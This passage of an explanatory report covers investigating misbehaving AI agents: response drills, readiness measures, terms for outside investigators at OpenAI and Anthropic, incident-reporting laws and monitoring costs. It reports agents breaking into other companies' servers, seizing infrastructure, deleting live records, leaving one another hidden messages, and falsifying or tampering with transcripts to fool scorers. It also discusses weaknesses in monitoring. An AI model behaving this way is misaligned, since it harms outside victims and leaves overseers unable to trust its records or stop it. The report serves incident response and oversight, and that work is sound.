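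The second step can also go wrong. The playbook from AI Investigations tells on-call responders to revoke the agent's credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and to kill the process only as a last resort. Suspending the agent first would prevent it from reacting to its loss of access by looking for another way in. Responders can try both orders in a drill and compare what evidence survives. The playbook also tells them not to ask the agent yet why it acted, because its answer would not be reliable testimony and the question would add text to the session they are trying to preserve.

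To explain the deletions, the team can ask for reruns, 15 with the tests connected to the live database and 15 with a temporary one. The organiser does these reruns beforehand, because the hidden instruction must stay in place without the team seeing it. With the temporary database, the four mistaken agents stop deleting live records, but the dishonest one keeps deleting them. A careful team will add that, by Wang and colleagues' calculation, seeing no such deletions in 15 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

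Two hours into the drill, a colleague playing a product manager asks the team to restart the agents because a release depends on them. Some teams will agree even after excellent analysis, because the manager is friendly and the cause seems clear.

A team that doesn't stop the agent in time fails the drill, however good its later work is. Otherwise, meeting five of the seven pass marks would be a respectable first result. In the review, each fault gets an owner and a repair date, and the next drill retests the failed steps with a different scenario.

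### Measuring readiness

Drills produce figures that an organisation can follow over time. The targets below are starting points and have no research behind them.

| Measure | How to take it | First target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find all affected runs | Plant a known number of runs and time the search until the last one turns up | 1 hour |
| Share of runs that can be retrieved | Pick 100 runs at random from the past six months and try to open each complete transcript | 95 of 100 |
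| Share of runs that can be replayed | Take 10 of those runs and try to restore the files, tools and model version | 7 of 10 |
| Time from alert to pause | Record it in planted incidents, including one at night | 30 minutes |
| Share of planted cases escalated | Count the cases that reach the incident owner | 9 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts on mistake or misalignment | Use 10 practice cases with a hidden cause, half of them deliberate | 8 of 10 |

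The organiser should draw the 100 runs from billing records or the system that starts the agents, because a sample from the log store would leave out runs that never reached it. Even if all 100 transcripts are found, about 3% of all transcripts could still be missing.

The target is eight correct verdicts out of ten, since someone who decided each case by coin toss would get at least eight right only about 5% of the time. The organiser should count "undecided" separately from wrong answers, because a team that admits it can't tell does less damage than one that clears an agent that misbehaved.

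The slowest response time deserves at least as much attention as the average, which can mislead. If a team pauses agents within ten minutes on weekdays and within six hours on Sundays, its average may look acceptable, but the next incident may well come on a Sunday, as OpenAI's alert of 19 July did.

### Whether practice helps, and how it can mislead

AI Investigations says that no established methodology exists yet for investigating AI systems, so a team that runs drills may practise the wrong methods. People who recommend drills in other fields often cite airlines and hospitals, which routinely rehearse emergencies, but their example doesn't show that drills would work for investigating agents. A pilot in a simulator practises fixed procedures for an aircraft whose faults engineers understand well.

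The support from specialists is mostly opinion. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements to AI security. They placed incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

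No one appears to have published a comparison of teams that practised for agent incidents with teams that did not. An organisation could start one by giving half of its on-call staff a drill and the other half only the written procedure, then testing everyone with the same planted incident a month later. Six people would be too few to show much, but several companies could pool their results.

Even if drills improve performance in later drills, practising on today's agents may prepare investigators poorly for future ones. In July, agents wrote openly in their reasoning about tampering with transcripts. An investigator who has practised on such agents may get used to searching for confessions, and then clear an agent that doesn't write any. Only five of METR's 44 cases could have fooled a user who looked more closely, so a team that worked through all of them would have practised mainly on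 easy ones. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, one of the investigators of the July attack writes that such incidents are difficult to understand and likely to get harder. The investigator adds that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI models that helped them. Later teams may have more reason to expect it.

Access to records, the authority to pause an agent and the habit of checking transcripts against independent logs are useful however well the agent hides its misbehaviour. Judging its motives depends far more on how open the agent is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that its methods should work on powerful AI systems, though not on superintelligent ones, because even a weaker investigator can watch how a stronger agent behaves when the circumstances change. Nobody has tested this on an agent that hides its aims well. Organisations can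 make practice harder by removing the reasoning from some transcripts, so that investigators have only the agent's actions to judge by. Developers can also train a model to misbehave covertly, as the post suggests, to find out where their methods fail.

The transfer objection is therefore a good reason to change what teams practise on, but a weaker reason not to practise, since an organisation that can't find its transcripts would do no better when investigating a capable agent.

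Practice can also make people too confident. In the drill above, the organiser knows that there were seven deletions and the team stops when it has found them, whereas in a real incident nobody can say when the search is complete. The organiser can reduce this problem by varying the number of planted runs, and occasionally planting none, so that the team has to decide when to stop looking. If the team passes every drill, the organiser should make them harder. Managers should receive the list of faults instead of a score, because the board could take a pass mark of five out of seven to mean that the organisation is ready for a real incident.

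Finally, routine cases may dull people's attention. Most minor incidents will turn out to be mistakes, and after a year of them an investigator may start assuming a mistake before opening the files. Practice cases with a hidden cause help, because the investigator knows that half of them are deliberate. Keeping full reviews rare also helps. The great majority of minor cases need only a quick verdict, and the quarterly review can go to a case like the skipped commit check, where the user's wishes were clear, the agent had a legitimate way to do the job and several explanations are still plausible.

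## Outside investigators and duties to report

One reason to admit outside investigators is that an internal team, however well practised, works for the company whose agents it is investigating. An internal investigator who concludes that a model is misaligned may be asking her employer to delay a release or alarm its investors, and the public can't tell whether she felt free to say so.

Outside investigators also find things staff have missed. METR's *Updates* page lists an exercise from October 2026 in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in the spring.

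Preparing for outside investigators can help an organisation find incidents it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed that the company's July search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, although Anthropic was again relying on Claude to review transcripts of Claude's own behaviour.

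### What METR wants an investigation to answer

METR published its proposal for independent investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should begin with the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards switched on?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
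- Did they take active steps to deceive people?
- Did separate copies of a model collude?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

They should then look for the root cause:

- Did particular training runs reward this kind of behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably remove the cause?

Investigators with good records can answer every question on the first list except the last. A transcript shows only what an agent did in the circumstances it met, so to learn what else it might have done, someone has to run the model again in different circumstances. The root cause is even harder to find, because much of the evidence is in training data that developers rarely show anyone.

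METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, interview staff, and have a model search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it would add ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data and sees how the behaviour changes. Because this work takes time, METR suggests using narrower inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner.

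### The terms at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigators who went to OpenAI after the July attack had agreed to answer seven specific questions. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI defined the period the investigation would cover. Most of the investigators' work covered the week from 7 to 13 July. The table compares their access with METR's proposal.

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
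|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the work |
| Read complete transcripts | More than a thousand unredacted transcripts, some with gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| Judge the planned fixes | OpenAI's remedies were out of scope |

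The investigators' scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators had no direct access to that infrastructure. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, except the general scope and terms of the arrangement, which it had agreed in advance to let them describe. They also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report.

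The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's policy. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, companies give METR access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. This is much better than a fee, but a company that dislikes a report can still decline to invite the investigators back. Investigators who hope to return therefore have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks them to be.

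Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a plane crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). Politicians also questioned OpenAI. A letter published by Capitol Releases (2026) accuses the company of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asks whether it restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due on 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

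Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call their visit an excellent precedent. They think it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers while the company is still working out what happened, and they credit OpenAI's staff with collecting data for them during an unusually busy period. OpenAI also invited them back twice when the first two days proved too short.

The evidence supports both views. The terms ruled out most of METR's own questions about root causes, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of how training had contributed and whether the fixes would work. But the investigators were free enough to contradict OpenAI about the agents' motive, a dispute that OpenAI's own report doesn't mention.

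### Who decides what gets published

Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a later Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The company now has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

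Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and much the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has given up any veto over their findings on risks, incidents and practices.

Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, partly to keep its findings out of court. If the best analysis is only in a memo to those lawyers, the exclusion of privileged material may prevent an outsider with an employee's laptop from reading it. A company that wants outside scrutiny should keep its factual timeline separate from its legal advice.

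Written rights are also a poor guide to how much readers will eventually see, as three reports on two companies show.

| Report | Evidence available to the outsiders | The company's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July attack (OpenAI, August) | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Redact anything non-public | No important redactions beyond those the report mentions |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (Anthropic, October) | One internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
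| How far AI speeds up research (Anthropic, November) | Sensitive internal data and interviews | Redact anything non-public | Most of the key evidence redacted |

The October review had the weakest protection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked the review, under terms that predate the new tiers. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. For the November report, METR could at least say when Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could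 help other developers speed up.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would give competitors a roadmap. The argument is reasonable for a report on how to build models faster. Incident investigators will face the same difficulty when they examine training, because the data and methods that might explain why an agent misbehaved are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. Outsiders can therefore expect developers to redact far more about why an agent misbehaved than about what happened.

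METR is also investigating Anthropic's own break-ins, under an agreement Anthropic announced on 9 September. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. These terms are clearly better than OpenAI's six days, at least on paper. The November report on research speed is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. By 23 November METR's list of updates contained no report on the break-ins, but the list also omits METR's report on the July attack, so this is only weak evidence that METR hadn't published one.

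Two organisations can also examine the same incident separately. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this on 4 August and published an independent report on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had no model to sell, but it wasn't neutral, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. This was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. A third investigator would have been better placed to judge how much the set-up and the model each contributed.

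### What to prepare before they arrive

An organisation should negotiate its contract with outside investigators before it has an incident, because in the first week its lawyers will want to restrict everything. The contract should let the investigators describe its terms, report any redaction and dispute it in public. It should limit redactions to named categories and give the company a deadline for requesting them, perhaps ten working days, so that a review can't delay publication indefinitely. The period under investigation should begin well before the first known misconduct. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an investigation limited to one week in July could not show how that began.

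Outsiders also need somewhere secure to work. The simplest arrangement is to give them company laptops and an office, so that the transcripts never leave the building. If the outsiders take anything away, the company should ask how they protect it. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. This restriction limits accidental leaks and the damage one dishonest insider could do.

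Data can take longer to prepare than expected, as it did at OpenAI, where the copy of the message board came late. A company can avoid such delays by rehearsing the export. In a rehearsal, someone picks a week from the past three months and produces every transcript, the matching network logs and a list of everything known to be missing. In a real investigation, the outsiders should draw their own random sample, so that what they read doesn't depend on the company's theory of the incident.

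Outside investigators also need a way to query the model. A developer may be right to cut off access to the weights after an incident, but it can keep one copy for approved investigators to run in a closed environment, with every query logged. Otherwise nobody can test whether the agent would have gone further.

Finally, the company has to make its staff available. One engineer who knows the log store should work with the investigators full time, because they will have new requests every day. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews. An employee whose warning went unanswered is unlikely to mention it in front of her manager.

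Few companies that only deploy agents will attract a research organisation such as METR. They can sign a similar contract with a security firm, but should check that it has someone who can read a transcript critically. Otherwise they may learn how the agent broke in but not why it tried. Two companies of similar size could also agree to review each other's worst case every year.

### What accident boards have that AI investigators lack

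The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can investigate without an invitation, issue subpoenas, take custody of wreckage and flight recorders, and question witnesses. Manufacturers and airlines take part because their engineers know the equipment best, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The board alone decides what caused the accident.

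The board makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. When a recommendation concerns the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to respond. US law bars courts from admitting the board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Separating causes from blame in this way gives engineers less to fear from speaking openly, though they still face ordinary lawsuits and regulators.

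Anthropic likens METR's presence to that of the examiners that regulators station permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can let the agreement end.

An article in Fortune calls for an AI regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. In the United States, state attorneys general now come closest to that role. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Such demands can produce evidence that a voluntary agreement would not. But their purpose is to enforce the law, so employees and their lawyers will choose their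 words carefully, and investigators trying to understand a model may learn less from their answers.

An accident board for AI would need several things that no one has yet given it:

- A legal duty on companies to report serious incidents to it and to preserve the model as well as the logs.
- The power to run that model, and to examine training data under strict secrecy, while publishing its conclusions without the developer's approval.
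- Public funding and a permanent staff, so that investigators depend on no company for computing power or the next invitation.
- Protection for what employees tell it, similar to the rule on accident reports.
- A minimum standard for agents' records. Airliners carry flight recorders because the law requires them, while developers decide for themselves what an agent's transcript contains.

Some of this is easier for aircraft because a crash is hard to miss. Anthropic took at least six months to notice what its agent had done in January, so an AI board would depend heavily on reports of minor cases. Ezell and colleagues say aviation and healthcare combine such reports, and an AI board could do the same to find patterns that no single case would show.

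The proposal would also create a security risk, because a board that held the weights and training data of several leading developers would be an extremely attractive target for thieves. The board could reduce this risk by inspecting the weights and data on the developers' premises, as METR does, but with the power to do so without the developers' consent.

### What the law requires

The laws that deal specifically with serious AI incidents mostly cover the developers of the largest models.

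| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Probably outside until they reach the market |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Inside if training used enough computing power |
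| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of comparable models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Probably as in California |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

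The July attack shows how an incident can fall outside these rules. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. The duties may still have applied, because a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. It would be odd if the duty to report depended on the model that played the smaller part, but a company in that position should assume that it does.

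California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so the law can cover a model used only inside the company. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It is less clear whether the attack was a critical safety incident. Breaking into another company's servers isn't enough by itself, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which nobody has reported in this case.

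The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. That exemption may not cover the agents that falsified their transcripts to fool the scorer in OpenAI's test, because the test was designed to measure hacking. But the law counts only events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, as catastrophic. Lawyers could need weeks to settle whether cheating on a test shows a materially greater risk of such an event, and the deadline is much shorter than that.

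Companies that only deploy agents usually fall outside all three laws, but general rules still apply to them. For instance, if an agent exposes the personal data of people in the EU, whether deliberately or by accident, the company responsible for the data must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

Most of these deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so they do little to make it look for one. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, and a company that never searched its old transcripts would have had nothing to report. Legislators could require periodic searches, and customers can already write them into contracts.

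It can also be unclear when an organisation discovered an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, but its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. A regulator may ask why the reporting period didn't start earlier, and a good decision log will help to answer that. The incident owner should also ask a lawyer about reporting as soon as an agent leaves its sandbox, without waiting for proof that it harmed somebody.

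The first report will nearly always come before the investigation is finished. Under the EU code, a five-day deadline starting on 20 July would have fallen on 25 July, but Wijk and colleagues didn't publish until 26 August. An early report should give the known facts, the systems affected and what the company has done to contain the incident, and mark any statement about motive as provisional. The code allows for incomplete early reports by calling for updates from signatories at least every four weeks while the incident remains open and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

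## What it costs, and the case against spending it

To meet a reporting deadline, an organisation must already have paid for the necessary records and people. No laboratory appears to have published what it spends on investigating its agents, although the July investigation, a very large one, used $400,000 of model time. Survey data is also limited. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. The share that could investigate an agent afterwards is probably smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it. An organisation therefore has to estimate its costs from published prices.

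### Storing and reading ten million sessions

Suppose a large firm's agents run ten million sessions a year, each with a 100,000-token transcript. At about four characters per token, that is 4 terabytes of text. If ordinary cloud storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it costs about $100 a month. Searchable storage costs far more. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists storage for its file search tool at 10 cents per gigabyte a day, or about $136,000 a year for the same text. The firm can avoid most of this cost by indexing only the times, run identifiers, tools and credential fingerprints, and leaving the full text in ordinary storage.

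Storage costs a small organisation very little. In *Soei* (2026), five months of one developer's agent transcripts took up 76 megabytes, and a condensed version took up 15.

File snapshots can cost much more than transcripts. If the firm saved a full 200-megabyte copy of the project for every session, the copies would fill 2,000 terabytes and cost $50,000 a month. But most of the copies would be nearly identical, so the firm could store each file once and then only the changes. At an assumed 1 megabyte of changes per session, that would take 10 terabytes and cost $250 a month. Software projects usually have a version history that already works this way, so the firm may need to log only the version's identifier and any files not yet saved to that history.

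Having a model read the text costs far more than storing it. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, costs $1 per million input tokens at the batch rate, which is half price for requests that can wait. Reading every session once would cost $1 million, and a 500-token verdict on each would add $30,000. The same reading with Claude Opus 5 would cost $2.5 million at the batch price in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*.

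Real sessions may be longer than assumed. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents had up to half an hour to answer a question from scanned US Treasury records, and those based on Claude and GPT models processed roughly 120,000 to 200,000 tokens of new text per attempt. Each transcript may also need more than one reading. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a program that makes about nine model calls to check a transcript for broken rules. If each call reread the whole transcript, the bill would rise to $9 million. In that study, 37% of the input came from a cache, which lets a model reuse recently processed text. If the same share were cached here, at a tenth of the usual price, the bill would be about $6 million. Asking all the questions in one call would avoid most of the extra cost, though the model might answer each one less carefully.

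Prices can also fall quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, by roughly 80% in July. A June budget for that model would now be about five times what the same usage costs.

### What filters and sampling save

Luna costs 10 cents per million tokens at the batch rate, so using it to read every session would cost $100,000. The table compares several ways of combining it with Terra. It assumes that 100 of the ten million sessions involve misbehaviour and that half of these are among the riskiest 5% of sessions, such as those where agents can reach outside systems. Terra recognises 90% of the bad sessions it reads, Luna flags 80% and fixed rules flag 40%. These rates are invented, so a firm would need to replace them with its own test results.

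| Plan | Cost of reading | Bad sessions found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Terra reads a random 1% | $10,000 | About 1 |
| Rules flag 5%, and Terra reads those and 1% of the rest | $60,000 | About 37 |
| Luna reads everything, and Terra reads the 2% that Luna flags | $120,000 | 72 |
| As above, but Terra also reads the riskiest 5% | $170,000 | 81 |
| Terra reads everything | $1,000,000 | 90 |

Replacing the rules with Luna costs about $1,700 for each extra case found. Having Terra also read the riskiest sessions costs about $5,600 per extra case, and having it read every session costs about $92,000 per extra case. A price of $92,000 would be low for finding a session in which an agent breaks into another company, but absurd for finding one in which it skips a commit check. The $170,000 plan is therefore the sensible choice here.

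Anthropic made a similar saving with the classifiers that check its models' output for policy violations. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers had added 23% to the computing cost of running the models. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged.

### People, pauses and replays

The rest of the budget depends mostly on how much staff time the work takes. The table assumes an hour of staff time costs $100 and an engineer costs $250,000 a year.

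| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Transcripts and changed files | $4,000 |
| Automated reading | The $170,000 plan | $170,000 |
| Human review | 10,000 false alarms at ten minutes each | $167,000 |
| Engineering | Two engineers spend six months connecting systems | $250,000 |
| Paused work | 50 unnecessary pauses, each costing ten people two hours | $100,000 |
| Replays | Four investigations of 2,600 runs each | $16,000 |
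| Investigators' time | Ten working days per investigation | $32,000 |

The total is about $740,000, excluding on-call pay and outside help. If a session costs about $1 in model use, the agents cost $10 million a year and the budget adds roughly 7% to that. The average attempt in *TreasuryQA Bench* cost $1.53, though many of those sessions were longer.

False alarms affect the total more than the price of storage does. If the monitor flagged 1% of harmless sessions instead of 0.1%, human review would cost about $1.7 million. Automatically checking flagged sessions more closely before human review may save money. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used an AI agent to look for faults in test tasks, at an average of about $0.60 per task with Claude Opus 4.7, while ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs nearly $17. Judging a suspicious transcript is different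 work, so the firm would first have to check how many real cases of misbehaviour such an agent dismisses.

Replays cost little compared with the people who design them. The budget allows for four explanations per investigation, each tested with 650 runs at $1.53 each. Investigators have to rerun the model that misbehaved, so they can't choose a cheaper one to save money. If that model happens to be inexpensive, the runs can cost much less. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), 4,047 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $164, or four cents each.

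### Plans for three sizes of organisation

| | Build first | Buy or share | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company using a vendor's agents | A list of agents and their owners, its own copy of the transcripts, a way to suspend each agent | Forensic help through an insurer or security firm | A standing team, hash chains, large experiments on motives |
| Firm with thousands of agents | One log format with run identifiers, monitoring by risk, an on-call rota | Storage, open-source scanners, joint drills with other firms | Complete file copies for routine work, research on model internals |
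| Frontier laboratory | Monitoring of training and tests as well as coding, a standing team, a closed environment for replays | Outside investigators, incident reports shared with other laboratories | Expensive models reading routine traffic, full investigations of every mistake |

A small company with 5,000 sessions a month could have Terra read all of them for about $6,000 a year, or Luna for $600, so it has little reason to sample. The difficulty is finding someone with time to set up the records and read the flags. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue*, Naynesh Patel of the consultancy Accenture suggests that a business should know four things about each agent: who owns it, what it may do, what evidence shows that it did it, and who can stop it. One person could write this down for a dozen agents in a day. Spending alerts on access keys, which METR added after its own security incidents,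 are also inexpensive.

The company should also find out which supplier holds which records. Bristows warns that even establishing what happened is difficult when responsibility is spread across several vendors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers encourage or provide investigations after an incident, including a reconstruction of the agent's tool calls and decisions. An investigation provided by the insurer would suit a company that needs an investigator once every few years. Before relying on a policy, the company should check that it covers such investigations and that the insurer's investigators have worked on incidents involving agents before.

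The worked budget fits the large firm. The firm should spend the first months on the log format and run identifiers, because adding them later means changing every team's software again. One or two people can review flags full time, and staff on the rota can handle the rest of the response.

A frontier laboratory would face a much larger bill. Pistillo and colleagues infer that Anthropic's main internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each is 100,000 tokens long, reading them all at Terra's price would cost $5 million to $10 million a week, or $260 million to $520 million a year. At Luna's price it would cost a tenth of that. A laboratory running its own models pays less than customers do, but the computing power it uses for reading cannot be used for research. It therefore needs cheap filters even more than the large firm does, and should reserve thorough reading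 for training runs and tests with reduced safeguards.

Laboratories could also save one another work by sharing incident reports. Gekker and colleagues note that a failure discovered by one organisation often remains unknown to others until it happens again. They propose a dedicated centre for sharing these reports, like those in finance and energy, possibly funded by membership fees. Rivals would need rules on competition law and liability before they could use it freely. METR charges no fee for an independent investigation, but the laboratory still has to supply model time and staff.

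### Whether prevention deserves the money

A security manager with two spare engineers could have them build a log store or remove permissions that agents don't need. Removing a permission limits the damage from agents that are confused, dishonest or under an attacker's control, even before anyone knows which. An investigation starts after the harm. Few people can investigate well, and many of them could be designing safeguards instead. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, well ahead of incident playbooks.

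The order was reversed for cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort required and with how much others are already doing. Permission frameworks were not in the top ten on that measure. But only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, and seven more judged difficulty. Their rankings also concern the whole field, so they are of little help in deciding where one company should assign its next engineer.

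A better reply is that replays and investigators' time account for only $48,000 of the $740,000 budget. Most of the rest pays for records, monitoring and pauses, which a company also needs for containment. Srikumar and Nguyen add that restricting agents works only against failures somebody has predicted. TechTarget gives the example that an agent that is only allowed to make payments can still pay the wrong person or the wrong amount.

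The objection holds where an obvious safeguard is missing. For example, a company whose agents all have an administrator password doesn't need an investigation to decide what to fix first.

### Written findings as evidence in court

A company that records that its staff saw a warning in May and did nothing gives its opponents in a lawsuit their best evidence. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, a law firm's article, warns that an unprotected forensic report can serve as a roadmap for plaintiffs. A company that never searches its old transcripts has no such report and often no reporting deadline. The incident may even go unnoticed, since neither of the first two victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed the break-ins. But if somebody else discovers the incident, as Hugging Face did, ignorance is a much worse defence because the company has to explain why it never looked.

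Lawyers in the United States usually try to protect an investigation's findings with legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, and with a related protection for documents prepared because of expected litigation. Using these protections may keep a company from learning how to prevent the next incident. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, found that lawyers often restrict who inside the company may see the findings and tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements. Law firms also increasingly ask for no final report.

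Courts can also reject a claim to privilege. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) reviews how US courts have ruled on such claims after data breaches. A court refused to protect a report for the bank Capital One, noting among other things that the bank had paid for the work from a "business critical" fund. In the case of the health insurer Premera, the security firm began reporting to lawyers, but its work didn't change. Hiring a security firm in advance, which is good preparation, can therefore weaken the claim to privilege. Debevoise calls this a Catch-22 and suggests separate contracts for ordinary work and for work directed by lawyers.

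Courts have been more favourable to companies that run two separate investigations. The retailer Target had one team inform its lawyers while another carried out an ordinary inquiry, and the court protected the first team's work. An organisation investigating an agent could do the same, but the ordinary team's findings, which are the ones engineers need, would remain unprotected. Privilege also doesn't generally cover the underlying facts, so a court may still demand the transcripts.

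In a blameless review, investigators examine how the tools, rules and deadlines made a mistake likely, and the company promises not to punish people who report their own honest errors. Staff are then more willing to admit that they dismissed an alert. But the promise doesn't bind courts or regulators, and it shouldn't protect a manager who knowingly ignored a danger. Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law so that material from an incident response stays confidential whether or not lawyers direct the work. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Until legislators adopt something similar, a company that investigates honestly takes on some legal risk.

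### Falling behind competitors

A laboratory that pauses a training run for three weeks to investigate it loses three weeks to its rivals. If this happens often enough, careful companies may lose customers and researchers, and developers that don't investigate may end up with the most capable agents, in which case the investigations would have made the world less safe.

Most of the work doesn't require a long pause, since investigators can read saved transcripts and rerun old cases while other agents keep working. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also argues that even a company in a race has reason to act against a misaligned model, because a model that sabotages research slows the company down. A laboratory that missed the kind of sabotage Gemini carried out in Lynch and colleagues' simulation could build months of work on a false result.

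This reply works only when the company itself suffers from the misbehaviour. If an agent mainly harms outsiders, or the remedy makes a model slower and less useful, the careful company is at a disadvantage to its rivals. Individual companies can't remove that disadvantage by investigating more efficiently, but rules that bind every competitor would reduce it.

### Learning of misbehaviour and changing nothing

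Some critics doubt that companies would act on what they found. They argue that developers have invested heavily in their models and won't withdraw them because an investigator reports a bad motive. OpenAI's staff saw the first message board in May, and the tests continued. Better evidence wouldn't change what such a company does, and the company might cite its investigation team as a sign of safety.

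*If we had a misalignment warning shot* replies that companies have many options besides doing nothing and withdrawing a model. They can monitor the model more strictly and accept that it becomes less useful, or give the safety team more staff and computing power. Managers who reject theoretical arguments about misalignment may also change their minds when they see a concrete case. OpenAI's response to the July attack gives this some support, since the company extended its monitoring and gave responders more authority to stop tests. But it did so after a public break-in at another company, and the sightings in May and June, which had stayed internal, didn't lead to comparable changes.

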